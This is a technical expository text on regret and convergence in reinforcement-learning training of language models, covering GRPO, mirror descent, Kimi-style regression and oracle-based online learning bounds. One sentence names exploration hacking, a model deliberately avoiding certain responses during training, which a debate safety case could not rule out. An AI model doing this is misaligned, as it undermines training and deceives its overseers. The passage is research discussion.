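Every run can converge while expected regret keeps growing, because convergence concerns where each run ends up and expected regret averages over all runs at a given time. In the two-action example, a share of runs of about $T^{-\Delta/\alpha}$ is still stuck after $T$ rounds. That share tends to zero, so each run recovers eventually. But every stuck run has lost about $\Delta T$ by then, and the share multiplied by this loss keeps growing. At $\alpha=5\Delta$ the share falls like $T^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds.

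Convergence implies that regret per round tends to zero in any one problem that satisfies the assumptions, but it doesn't give a speed of convergence that holds across problems, and convergence can take many updates. *Small steps no more* simulates a problem with four actions whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million updates at each learning rate. All runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 had not converged by the end. An earlier theorem by Mei and colleagues would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007 in this problem.

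### Groups without signal

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and takes each response's reward minus the group's average as its advantage. (It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. When answers are right or wrong and the model is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability

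$$p^G+(1-p)^G,$$

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) notes. Success rates near 1 produce silent groups as often as success rates near 0:

| Success probability | Silent groups, $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost none |

At $p=0.01$ with 16 samples, about 85% of groups contain no success and so contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. These groups don't bias the estimate. Before division by the standard deviation, the group estimate equals the true gradient times $1-1/G$ on average, and that average includes the groups with no success. But they do increase the number of samples needed. The developer needs about 6.7 groups, or 108 responses, on average to get one informative group.

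A group with both right and wrong responses can still give a weak signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, the update for that prompt is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average directions of the right and wrong responses. This factor is 0.24 when one of 16 responses is right and 0.5 when half are right.

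Measurements from training runs show that silent groups are common:

- *Knapsack RL* (2025) tracks the share of individual responses with a non-zero gradient. It stayed above 40% from roughly the 70th to the 600th iteration, then fell to about 20% by the 1,000th.
- *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of GRPO groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. It also derives the success rate below which most groups are silent, which works out at about 4% for groups of 16.
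- In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025), Qwen models had more silent groups late in training on prompts whose text they found predictable, because they soon answered more of those prompts correctly every time.

The reason a prompt gives little or no learning signal matters more for regret than how often this happens. A prompt that the model always gets right has almost no regret left to remove. A prompt that it nearly always gets wrong adds close to a full unit of regret in every round if a right answer exists, and provides almost no information about how to improve. A measurement that counts both kinds of prompt together can't show how much regret remains uncorrected.

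A KL penalty still affects the update when every response in a group gets the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collects 190 problems from the MATH benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time in 512 attempts. In training on these problems, the penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the model near its reference policy. Failing all 512 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.5% success rate would fail all 512 about 8% of the time.

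Developers have several remedies for groups whose responses all receive the same reward and so provide no learning signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects these groups and resamples. Other methods give more training to neglected tasks or derive a substitute signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. Resampling fills the batch with usable gradients, but it does not by itself raise the probability of a rare success.

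### Responses that the model never samples

A mixed group still gives no direct information about the responses it doesn't contain. Suppose every response has its own logit. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the terms in $\pi_t(a)$ cancel, and the logit of an unsampled response does not change. Its probability changes only because the softmax renormalizes.

This can lower the probability of good responses that weren't sampled. Let A and B be two right answers with probability 0.01 each, and spread the remaining 0.98 over a vast number of wrong answers. Suppose a group of 16 contains A once and 15 different wrong answers. With $\alpha=1$, A's logit rises by 0.059 and its probability rises to 0.0106. The sampled wrong answers were so rare that lowering their logits frees almost no probability, so A's gain comes from all the other responses, including B, which falls from 0.01 to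 0.009994. B's loss is tiny, but the next group is now more likely to contain A and less likely to contain B.

*BroRL* (2025) studies this effect in a simulation that draws $N$ samples per step for 1,000 steps and tracks the total probability of all correct tokens. With few samples per step, that total grew slowly and sometimes fell, while with very many, every correct token gained probability. The paper therefore recommends using computation for more samples per prompt rather than more steps.

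Convergence theorems avoid this problem because they cover runs that sample every relevant action infinitely often. A real run may visit a prompt 20 times and sample 16 responses each time. If the right answers have a total probability of 0.001, there is a 73% chance that none of the 320 responses is right. A model might also deliberately avoid certain responses. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues could not rule it out in their safety case for debate.

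### When the reward changes

The regret and convergence theorems above for the sampled policy gradient all assume that each action's mean reward stays fixed. Jia and Ouyang's discrete-time result lets the noise distribution, but not the mean reward, depend on earlier rounds. Exp3 is the only method in this section with a guarantee against a judge or opponent that learns, and that guarantee is vacuous when the actions are texts.

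Sampling doesn't fix the linear regret that exact gradients incur in matching pennies with a useless third action. The sampled update equals the exact one on average, so with a small learning rate the learner should follow nearly the same path over a long run and again incur linear regret. This includes the rate $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, which works well for two actions with fixed rewards. A larger rate moves the learner faster but brings back the risk of getting stuck, and no constant rate is known to give sublinear regret against every sequence of rewards.

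With sampled feedback, some changes also go unnoticed at first. Suppose a debater has stopped raising an objection because its opponent always had an answer, and the opponent then forgets the answer. Full feedback would include the objection's new value in the next round, but with sampled feedback the debater gets no evidence of that value until it tries the objection again. If the objection's probability has fallen to 0.0001 and each update uses 1,000 responses, this takes about ten updates on average, and the first success raises the probability only slightly.

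## Does the guarantee survive when one neural network serves every prompt?

The guarantee does not hold in general when all prompts share one set of weights. Regret can then grow linearly, even with exact gradients and a fixed reward, because the network may be unable to make the multiplicative weights update. A regret bound still holds, but with an extra error term for each round. Several theorems show that training simplified networks still reaches the optimum, but they all assume a fixed reward.

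### Two prompts, one parameter

A simple example is a model with a single weight $\theta$ that answers two equally frequent yes-or-no questions. The right answer is yes to the first and no to the second. The model answers yes to the first with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and to the second with probability $\sigma(2\theta)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $\theta=0$ it answers each question correctly half the time.

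Multiplicative weights would raise the log-odds of yes by $\eta$ on the first question and lower them by $\eta$ on the second. In this model the log-odds are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, which always move in the same direction, so no change in $\theta$ produces that update, and a step that helps one question hurts the other. If a batch contains only the first question and training moves $\theta$ from 0 to 1, success rises from 50% to 73% on the first question and falls from 50% to 12% on the second.

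The highest expected reward this model can reach is 0.575, at $\theta\approx-1.06$, where it gets the first question right 26% of the time and the second 89%. A comparator that answers each question separately gets a reward of 1, so regret against it grows by at least 0.425 per round, whichever algorithm trains the model.

Regret can still be linear even if we limit the comparator to policies that the model can represent. If $\theta$ starts at 2, gradient ascent increases it forever. The model gets closer to always answering the first question correctly and the second incorrectly, and its expected reward climbs from 0.45 towards 0.5. To reach the policy with an expected reward of 0.575, it would have to pass through policies with lower expected reward than its current one, so its regret grows by at least 0.075 per update. The natural policy gradient fails in the same way, because with one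 weight it only rescales the gradient.

A language model has billions of weights, so in principle it can separate most pairs of prompts. But training still has to trade accuracy on some prompts for accuracy on others. Peng and colleagues note that a shared network makes larger errors in situations that are rare in the training data and smaller errors in common ones as a result of this tradeoff.

### A regret bound with approximation error

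Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a lemma that measures the cost of imperfect updates. Suppose that each round changes the weights by $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta w_t$. To first order, the log-probability of a response then changes by $\eta\,w_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Multiplicative weights would change it by $\eta A_t(x,y)$, where $A_t$ is the advantage. For a comparator $\pi$, the approximation error is the average difference on the comparator's own responses:

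$$\mathrm{err}_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A_t(x,y)-w_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(y\mid x)\big].$$

The proof follows the KL divergence from the comparator to the learner, as the proof for multiplicative weights does. It assumes that $w_t$ has length at most $W$ and that the gradient of $\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance in the weights. One update then reduces the KL divergence by at least

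$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi}\big[w_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(y\mid x)\big]-\frac{\eta^2\beta W^2}{2}.$$

The average advantage of the comparator's responses equals its lead over the learner in that round. Substituting the definition of $\mathrm{err}_t$ and adding up the rounds gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\beta W^2T}{2}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t.$$

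The first two terms have the same form as the bound for separate logits, with $\beta W^2/2$ in place of $1/8$. With the best $\eta$, they sum to $W\sqrt{2\beta T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}$. Agarwal and colleagues state the lemma for a fixed reward, but the proof treats each round separately, so the lemma also holds when the reward changes between rounds.

If every response has its own logit, setting $w_t=A_t$ makes the error zero. If the error stays at 0.05 per update, it adds 500 to the bound over 10,000 updates and 5,000 over 100,000. Lowering the learning rate doesn't reduce this addition, because the last sum in the bound doesn't contain $\eta$. The bound guarantees no regret only if the accumulated error grows more slowly than $T$.

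Regret is linear in the two-question model, although the linear upper bound alone doesn't prove it. At $\theta=0$, the learner is 0.5 behind the comparator that answers both questions correctly. The natural policy gradient there has $w_t=-0.2$ and an error of 0.45, so only a tenth of the gap turns into progress towards the comparator. At $\theta\approx-1.06$, $w_t$ is zero and the error equals the entire remaining gap of 0.425 in every round.

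The natural policy gradient computes $w_t$ by regression, as the vector whose predictions $w\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(y\mid x)$ are closest to the advantages in squared error. That squared error is averaged over the current policy's responses, whereas $\mathrm{err}_t$ is averaged over the comparator's. If the regression is off by 0.5 on a correct proof that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts, the mistake adds only 0.00025 to the mean squared error. But if the comparator always writes that proof, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 0.5.

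Agarwal and colleagues split the error into two parts. The first comes from estimating the regression with finitely many samples. It shrinks as the learner draws more, but it is multiplied by a factor that is large when the learner's samples provide little information about the comparator's responses. The second, which they call transfer error, is the error that remains on the comparator's responses when the regression fits the learner's own responses as well as possible. Drawing more samples from the same policy does not reduce it.

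### Why Adam is not a natural gradient

Developers rarely compute the Fisher matrix for a large network. Many use Adam, an optimizer that smooths each weight's gradient over recent updates and divides it by a running root-mean-square of that weight's past gradients. Like the natural policy gradient, Adam rescales the gradient, so it might approximate that method.

Adam and the natural gradient differ even with one logit per action. The ordinary gradient for action $a$ is $\pi(a)A(a)$, and the inverse Fisher matrix removes the factor $\pi(a)$. If the gradients are exact and change slowly, Adam divides $\pi(a)A(a)$ by roughly its own absolute value, so every logit moves up or down by about the learning rate. This removes $\pi(a)$ too, but it also removes the size of the advantage, so the logit of an action with an advantage of 0.01 rises as fast as that of an action with an advantage of 0.9.

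With one sampled response per update, a rare action's gradient is nearly zero except when the learner samples that action. The gradient's root-mean-square is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\pi(a)}$. Adam divides by this value, so its average step is still proportional to $\sqrt{\pi(a)}$. At a probability of 0.0001, the step is about 100 times smaller than for a common action, compared with 10,000 times smaller for the plain gradient.

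In a network, Adam is further limited because it keeps only one scale per weight, whereas the Fisher matrix also captures how pairs of weights jointly affect the policy. The regret lemma still applies, because it holds for any bounded $w_t$, including Adam's. But Adam does not fit $w_t$ to the advantages, so nothing in its design keeps the error small.

### When a poor fit does no harm

A large regression error does not always prevent convergence. The clearest results concern one prompt and a linear model, in which each action has a fixed feature vector $\phi_a$ and its logit is $\phi_a\cdot\theta$. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, compare three such problems. Each has four actions that earn 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the problems differ only in which action has which features:

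| Features, best action first | Best linear fit to the rewards | Error of the fit | Policy gradient ends at | Natural policy gradient ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | 14.2 | best action | best action |
| (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 4, −2, −1, 2 | 14.3 | second-best | best action |
| (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | 14.6 | best action | second-best |

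The errors are almost equal, and all are far larger than the biggest difference between two rewards, yet the outcomes differ. The natural policy gradient's outcome depends on which action has the highest fitted value, because each round adds $\eta$ times the fitted values to the logits. The method therefore reaches the optimum from every starting point exactly when the fit ranks the best action first, and in that case it converges exponentially fast. On the first problem it took fewer than 100 updates, while the plain policy gradient took millions.

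In the third problem, the natural policy gradient loses one unit of reward per update indefinitely. Its regret grows linearly because of the update direction computed by the regression, even though the model can represent a nearly perfect policy. With weights of $(-c,0)$ and a large $c$, the policy takes the best action almost always.

The plain policy gradient has different requirements. Mei and colleagues proposed a pair of conditions for its convergence, but Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, report a counterexample and replace one of them. Their theorem requires some setting of the weights to rank all actions in the same order as their rewards. It also requires, for any action $i$ that is better than both $j$ and $k$,

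$$(\phi_i-\phi_j)\cdot(\phi_{\star}-\phi_k)\;\ge\;0,$$

where $\phi_\star$ belongs to the best action, with strict inequality if $i$ is the best action or $j=k$. Moving the weights along $\phi_i-\phi_j$ makes the model prefer $i$ to $j$. The condition means that learning this preference never makes the best action less likely relative to $k$. Separate logits satisfy it automatically.

Under these conditions, Lin and colleagues show that the sampled policy gradient converges at rate $1/T$ if the learning rate is small enough for the problem. It also converges eventually at any constant learning rate. However, the plain policy gradient can fail even when the features fit the rewards perfectly. Mei and colleagues construct an example with three actions, whose rewards of 4, 2 and −2 are exactly linear in their features, where it fails to reach the best action from some starting weights. They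 leave problems with more than one state to future work, so the conditions do not yet cover a model that serves many prompts.

### Neural networks

Another way to control the error is to make the network wide. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that a variant of PPO with two-layer networks converges to the optimum at a sublinear rate if the networks are wide enough. A very wide network can fit a new target while each weight barely moves, so it behaves almost like a linear model with a rich set of features. As a result, each round's regression comes close to the mirror descent update.

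Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023), in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, allow any architecture. In each round the learner fits a new network $f_{t+1}$ to the current long-run values plus a multiple of the previous network's outputs, and then turns the result into a policy:

$$f_{t+1}\approx Q_t+\frac{\eta_{t-1}}{\eta_t}f_t,\qquad \pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto e^{\eta_t f_{t+1}(s,a)}.$$

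If the fit is exact, this method is multiplicative weights in every state. Unlike the natural policy gradient, it can use the network's full flexibility for the fit and data from any distribution. If the step size $\eta_t$ grows geometrically, the optimization part of the gap shrinks exponentially, and only the part due to regression error remains. For shallow networks, Alfano and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$.

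Neither result shows how large the errors are in a deep language model. Their size depends on the model, the prompts and the reward, and the theorems either take it as given or assume it is small.

### Approximate policy mirror descent

Huang and colleagues ask how accurately training must solve each round to keep the benefits of mirror descent. Their method, approximate policy mirror descent, works as follows:

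1. Reset the reference policy to the latest policy $\pi_t$. This defines a target $\pi^\star_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}$, the exact multiplicative weights update.
2. Starting from $\pi_t$, run an inner loop of gradient steps until the policy is close to the target. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$.
3. Repeat for $T$ outer rounds.

Let $C$ again be the coverage of the initial model. The theorem requires every outer round to satisfy

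$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi^\star_t)\;\le\;\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\ln(eT)}.$$

The final policy then has a gap of at most

$$J^\star-J(\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{\ln(2C)}{\eta T},$$

compared with $\ln C/(\eta T)$ for exact updates. The approximation costs almost nothing, provided that every round meets the tolerance.

That tolerance is extremely strict. With a coverage of 10 and 100 outer rounds, it is $1/(64\times10\times10{,}000\times5.6)$, or about $2.8\times10^{-8}$ nats. If the target policy answers a question correctly with probability 0.5, a policy that does so with probability 0.5001 is already most of the way to the limit. If the tolerance is met and $\eta=1$, the final gap is at most 0.03. The theorem also guarantees that, on at least 79% of prompts, every policy in the run produces optimal responses at least half as often as the initial model.

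The size of the tolerance follows from how errors compound. Suppose the optimal responses have total probability $1/C$ and each inaccurate update removes a fraction $\delta$ of it. Each such update changes the KL divergence by only about $\delta^2/(2C)$. To keep this probability from shrinking by more than a constant factor over $T$ rounds, $\delta$ must be about $1/T$, so the tolerance must be of order $1/(CT^2)$ if all errors fall on the optimal responses. The rest of the theorem's constant comes from its proof.

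The condition is sufficient, but Huang and colleagues do not show that it is necessary. Errors in a real run may not all fall on the best responses. Common practice is far looser than the condition. Huang and colleagues report that developers typically take one to four gradient steps per batch and often drop the penalty.

If a run meets the tolerance, the theorem also bounds its regret. The tolerance for $T$ rounds is stricter than the tolerance for fewer rounds, so the bound on the gap holds after every outer round. Adding up the gaps gives regret of at most $\frac{\ln(2C)}{\eta}(1+\ln T)$ over the outer rounds, which is sublinear in $T$.

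All of this assumes a fixed reward. Under a fixed reward, exact updates never lower the total probability of the optimal responses, and the proof relies on the approximate updates nearly preserving this property. When the reward changes, the response that is best in hindsight may score worse than others for a long time and become very rare. A serious error in its probability would then barely affect the KL divergence, but it would count in full toward the regret against a comparator that always gives that response. The tolerance on KL divergence therefore doesn't give a no-regret guarantee against a judge or opponent that is also learning.

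### What the inner loops cost

Huang and colleagues assume a linear softmax policy when they count gradient steps and samples. The features $\phi(x,y)$ of a whole response are frozen, and training adjusts only the $d$ weights on top of them. They also assume that the reward is linear in the same features, $r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_\star$. The policy can then make the multiplicative weights update by adding $\eta\theta_\star$ to its weights. These assumptions rule out conflicts like the one between the two questions, so the only remaining difficulty is finding the update from samples.

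The simplest inner loop is gradient ascent on the penalized reward, as in PPO without clipping (they also analyze a clipped variant). For accuracy $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of gradient steps of order

$$\frac{C\,B^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the size of the features times the size of $\theta_\star$. The number of samples is larger by a factor of about $d$. The exponent 3 has a simple origin. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ outer rounds, which makes the tolerance about $\varepsilon^2/C$, and the inner loop needs a number of steps inversely proportional to the tolerance. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the total cost by eight.

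The strong penalty keeps each inner problem manageable. With $\eta=1/B$, no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^8$ during an inner loop, and the target never exceeds the current policy by more than a factor of $e^4$. These constants are large, but they don't depend on the number of possible responses. The objective has no bad plateaus within that region. The plain policy gradient lacks this protection. It can fail in the example with rewards of 4, 2 and −2, even though the reward is exactly linear, and it can need exponentially many steps with separate logits, which are a special case of linear features. If the rewards lack structure of this kind, worst-case hardness results limit what any efficient method can achieve.

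### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

The inner loop can also be a regression, like the one that Moonshot uses for its Kimi models. It fits each response's log-ratio, $\ln\pi_\theta(y)-\ln\pi_t(y)$, to its value under the exact update, which satisfies

$$\frac1\eta\ln\frac{\pi^\star_t(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=r(y)-b_t,\qquad b_t=\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta r(y')}\big].$$

The difficulty is $b_t$, an average over all possible responses.

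REBEL, a method from 2024, removes it by comparing two responses to the same prompt. For a pair $y$ and $y'$, it minimizes

$$\Big(\frac1\eta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\frac1\eta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_t(y')}-\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]\Big)^2.$$

$b_t$ cancels because it is the same for both responses. Huang and colleagues analyze a version that draws both responses from the current policy. The exact minimizer of its loss is the multiplicative weights update. For linear softmax policies, the loss is a convex quadratic, so gradient descent can find its global minimum.

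Moonshot instead replaces $b_t$ with the average reward $\bar r$, so the loss is the square of $\frac1\eta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-(r(y)-\bar r)$. This introduces a bias. The advantages $r(y)-\bar r$ average to zero under $\pi_t$, but the log-ratios average to $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative unless the policy stays the same. So no policy can match the advantages exactly, and the loss contains an extra term, $\frac{1}{\eta^2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta)^2$, that pulls the policy back towards $\pi_t$.

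For linear softmax policies the costs are as follows, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Inner loop | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized reward, no clipping | $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $d\,CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ |
| REBEL with pairs from the current policy | $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Kimi's average-reward baseline | $C^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $d\,C^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |

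In theory, Kimi's method needs more outer rounds because it requires a stronger penalty to keep the bias small. Estimating $b_t$ from extra samples allows a weaker penalty and reduces the number of gradient steps by a factor of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, but it increases the number of samples by the same factor.

Xu and colleagues show that the exact solution with the average-reward baseline maximizes expected reward minus two penalties, the usual KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of $(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)-1)^2$ over responses from $\pi_t$. The chi-squared penalty discourages large changes in probability much more strongly than KL does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. At $\eta=1$, multiplicative weights would raise that to 23% in one update, and Kimi's method would raise it to 22%. At $\eta=10$, the figures are 99.96% and about 75%.

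Using the average reward as the baseline, as Kimi does, helps when samples are few, because one correct response changes it much less. With $\eta=10$ and a success rate of 1%, the correct $b_t$ is 0.54. An estimate of $b_t$ from 15 other responses is 0 if none is right, which happens 86% of the time, and 0.73 if one is right. Multiplied by $\eta$, that difference shifts the target log-ratios by 7.3. The average reward rises only from 0 to 0.067, which shifts them by 0.67. However, Kimi's baseline is further from the correct value on average.

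Xu and colleagues tested these methods by training two Qwen models on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. They measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO (a GRPO variant with whole-response probability ratios) | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Kimi's baseline, best setting | 19.6% | 44.0% |

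Regression on an estimated $b_t$ was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much stronger penalty. On the smaller model, an ordinary policy gradient with fresh samples for every step reached 18.5%, close to the 19.6% of Kimi's method. The main practical gain from Kimi's method was therefore speed. It took 16 gradient steps on each large batch of responses and trained 4.6 times faster per token.

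These experiments measured final accuracy rather than regret, and they used values of $\eta$ from 10 to 200, which the convergence theorem for Kimi's baseline doesn't cover. The theorem requires $\eta$ to shrink like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ as the target error $\varepsilon$ decreases. At the values used, the bias is large, and the method no longer closely approximates multiplicative weights.

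## Can any efficient algorithm have no regret over so many responses?

No efficient algorithm can have no regret over so many responses in the worst case, unless it can call on a very powerful subroutine. When rewards change arbitrarily, keeping regret low over $N$ responses takes computing time of order $\sqrt N$, even for a learner that can find the best response to all past play in a single step. Part of the obstacle is therefore in the problem itself and would remain if another algorithm replaced the policy gradient. A subroutine that also handles random noise avoids the $\sqrt N$ limit, but gradient training of a network is not such a subroutine.

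### A lower bound that allows perfect best responses

Full feedback would remove the factor of $N$ from Exp3's regret bound, but it leaves a computational problem. For the $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens, multiplicative weights started from equal probabilities needs only about 5,800 rounds to bring regret per round down to 0.1, but it has to update $10^{50}$ weights in every round.

In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) asked how much it would help to have an optimization oracle, a subroutine that takes the opponent's past moves and returns, in one step, a response with the highest total reward against them.

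The hard case is a game with $N=n^2$ numbered responses, split into $n$ blocks of $n$. One random response from each block goes on a secret list. A response earns 1 if it and the opponent's move are both on the list and its number is at least as high as the move's, and 0 otherwise. The opponent plays the listed responses in order, one per round, so the last response on the list would earn 1 in every round.

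Before round $t$, the learner can ask the oracle for the best response to the first $t-1$ moves. The oracle can return the opponent's latest move, which is a correct answer because it ties with every later response on the list. The learner has already seen that response, and it earns 0 in round $t$ because the opponent has moved on to a higher number. To do better, the learner must find a secret response in a later block by trial, which takes about $n/2$ lookups on average. Hazan and Koren prove that no algorithm can get average regret below one half in less than order $\sqrt N$ time. For $10^{50}$ texts, $\sqrt N$ is $10^{25}$. They also give an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

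The limit also applies to finding equilibria. In a second construction, every strategy has a strength and the stronger one wins. The best-response oracle returns a strategy only one step stronger than those it is given. Two players who repeatedly query it improve each time, but they may need about $\sqrt N$ time to get within a quarter of the game's value.

If each round's rewards are instead independent draws from one fixed distribution, a learner with the oracle needs only about $\ln N$ draws to find a nearly optimal response. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) proves a similar gap for yes-or-no prediction when some rule in the learner's class is always right. An adversary can force at most $d$ mistakes on an ideal learner with unlimited computation, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class. A learner that can access the class only through an optimization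 oracle makes on the order of $2^d$ mistakes in the worst case. For $d=20$, that is about a million mistakes instead of 20.

### Follow the perturbed leader

Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, found that a small change to the oracle removes the exponential cost. They let the learner add a random linear term to the objective before asking for the optimum. Let $\theta$ be the $d$ weights of a model and $J_t(\theta)$ its expected reward in round $t$. Their method, follow the perturbed leader, repeats these steps:

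1. Draw a vector $\sigma$ of $d$ independent exponential random numbers, each with mean $1/\eta$.
2. Ask the oracle for the weights that maximize $\sum_{s<t}J_s(\theta)+\sigma\cdot\theta$.
3. Play those weights in round $t$, then observe the function $J_t$.

In the secret-list game, many responses tie for best, and the oracle returned the least useful of them. Noise breaks the tie at random, so the oracle can reveal a response from a later block. (Writing each response's number in binary keeps the noise down to $\log_2N$ coordinates.)

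The regret proof is short for a single weight. Suppose that $\theta$ lies in an interval of length $D$ and that the reward changes by at most $G$ per unit of $\theta$. A learner that could play the next round's choice, $\theta_{t+1}$, in round $t$ would have regret of at most $D/\eta$, which is the cost of the noise. The real learner is one step behind, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T]\;\le\;\frac D\eta+G\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,|\theta_t-\theta_{t+1}|.$$

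Raising $\sigma$ by $2G$ outweighs the effect of any one round's reward, so both $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ end up at least as high as either was before. But when $\eta$ is small, this shift barely changes the exponential distribution. Agarwal and colleagues deduce that the average distance between successive choices is at most $2\eta GD$. With the best $\eta$, regret is at most $2\sqrt2\,GD\sqrt T$. The argument doesn't require $J_t$ to be concave.

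For models with many weights, Agarwal and colleagues obtained regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, improved this to $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the weight space and the steepness of the rewards. The bound also holds against an opponent who reacts to earlier play if the learner draws fresh noise each round. If both players in a zero-sum game use the method, they reach an approximate equilibrium in which each plays a mixture of many networks.

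The algorithm must choose its weights with some randomness, because Suggala and Netrapalli prove that no deterministic rule can have vanishing average regret on arbitrary nonconvex losses. This result doesn't apply to multiplicative weights with one logit per response, which sets the probabilities directly, because expected reward is linear in those probabilities. Penalizing large weights cannot replace the randomness. Agarwal and colleagues describe a one-weight network whose output is zero for every negative input. Slightly negative and very negative weights then give the same predictions, so pulling the weight towards zero does not stop the optimum from jumping between rounds.

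### Why gradient training is not the oracle

Suggala and Netrapalli defend the oracle assumption by observing that stochastic gradient descent seems to find nearly global optima reasonably fast, even for deep networks. This describes much supervised learning fairly well, but follow-the-perturbed-leader requires more.

Their theorem gives the $\sqrt T$ rate if the oracle's error on total reward is at most about $1/\sqrt T$. For 10,000 rounds, that means coming within about 0.01 of the best achievable total, which may be in the thousands. Gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to be that accurate. In the model that answers two questions with one weight, it could fall at least 75 short of the best total after 1,000 rounds.

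The objective also includes every past reward function, so a developer whose judge changes each round would have to keep all the earlier judges and optimize against them together. An ordinary run takes a few steps on the latest reward. Sampling noise in the gradient does not replace $\sigma$, because it largely averages out over many steps, while $\sigma$ stays fixed until the oracle finishes optimizing.

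Even with a perfect oracle, the bound would be far too weak for a large network. If the network has $d = 10^9$ weights, $d^{3/2}/\sqrt T$ falls below 1 only after $10^{27}$ rounds.

### Local regret

A different response is to aim for less. Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, define local regret, which measures whether small changes to the weights would have helped. Let $F_{t,w}(\theta)$ be the average of the last $w$ reward functions, up to and including round $t$. If the weights can take any value, local regret is

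$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla F_{t,w}(\theta_t)\big\|^2.$$

After each round, their algorithm runs gradient ascent on the average of the last $w$ reward functions until the gradient's length is at most $\delta/w$, for a chosen tolerance $\delta$. If no reward function has a gradient longer than $L$, local regret is at most $(\delta+2L)^2\,T/w^2$, and the algorithm takes on the order of $Tw$ gradient steps in total. With $L=\delta=1$ and a window of 100 rounds, the squared length of this average's gradient is at most 0.0009 per round on average.

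The window is necessary because, if $w=1$, an adversary can flip the sign of the reward at random and leave the learner with a large gradient about half the time, so local regret grows in proportion to $T$. Hazan and colleagues note that generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to detect it, are usually trained in a way that is close to the case $w=1$. Fine-tuning against only the latest version of a judge also resembles that case. Keeping a buffer of past opponents, a known way to stabilize such training, corresponds to a larger window.

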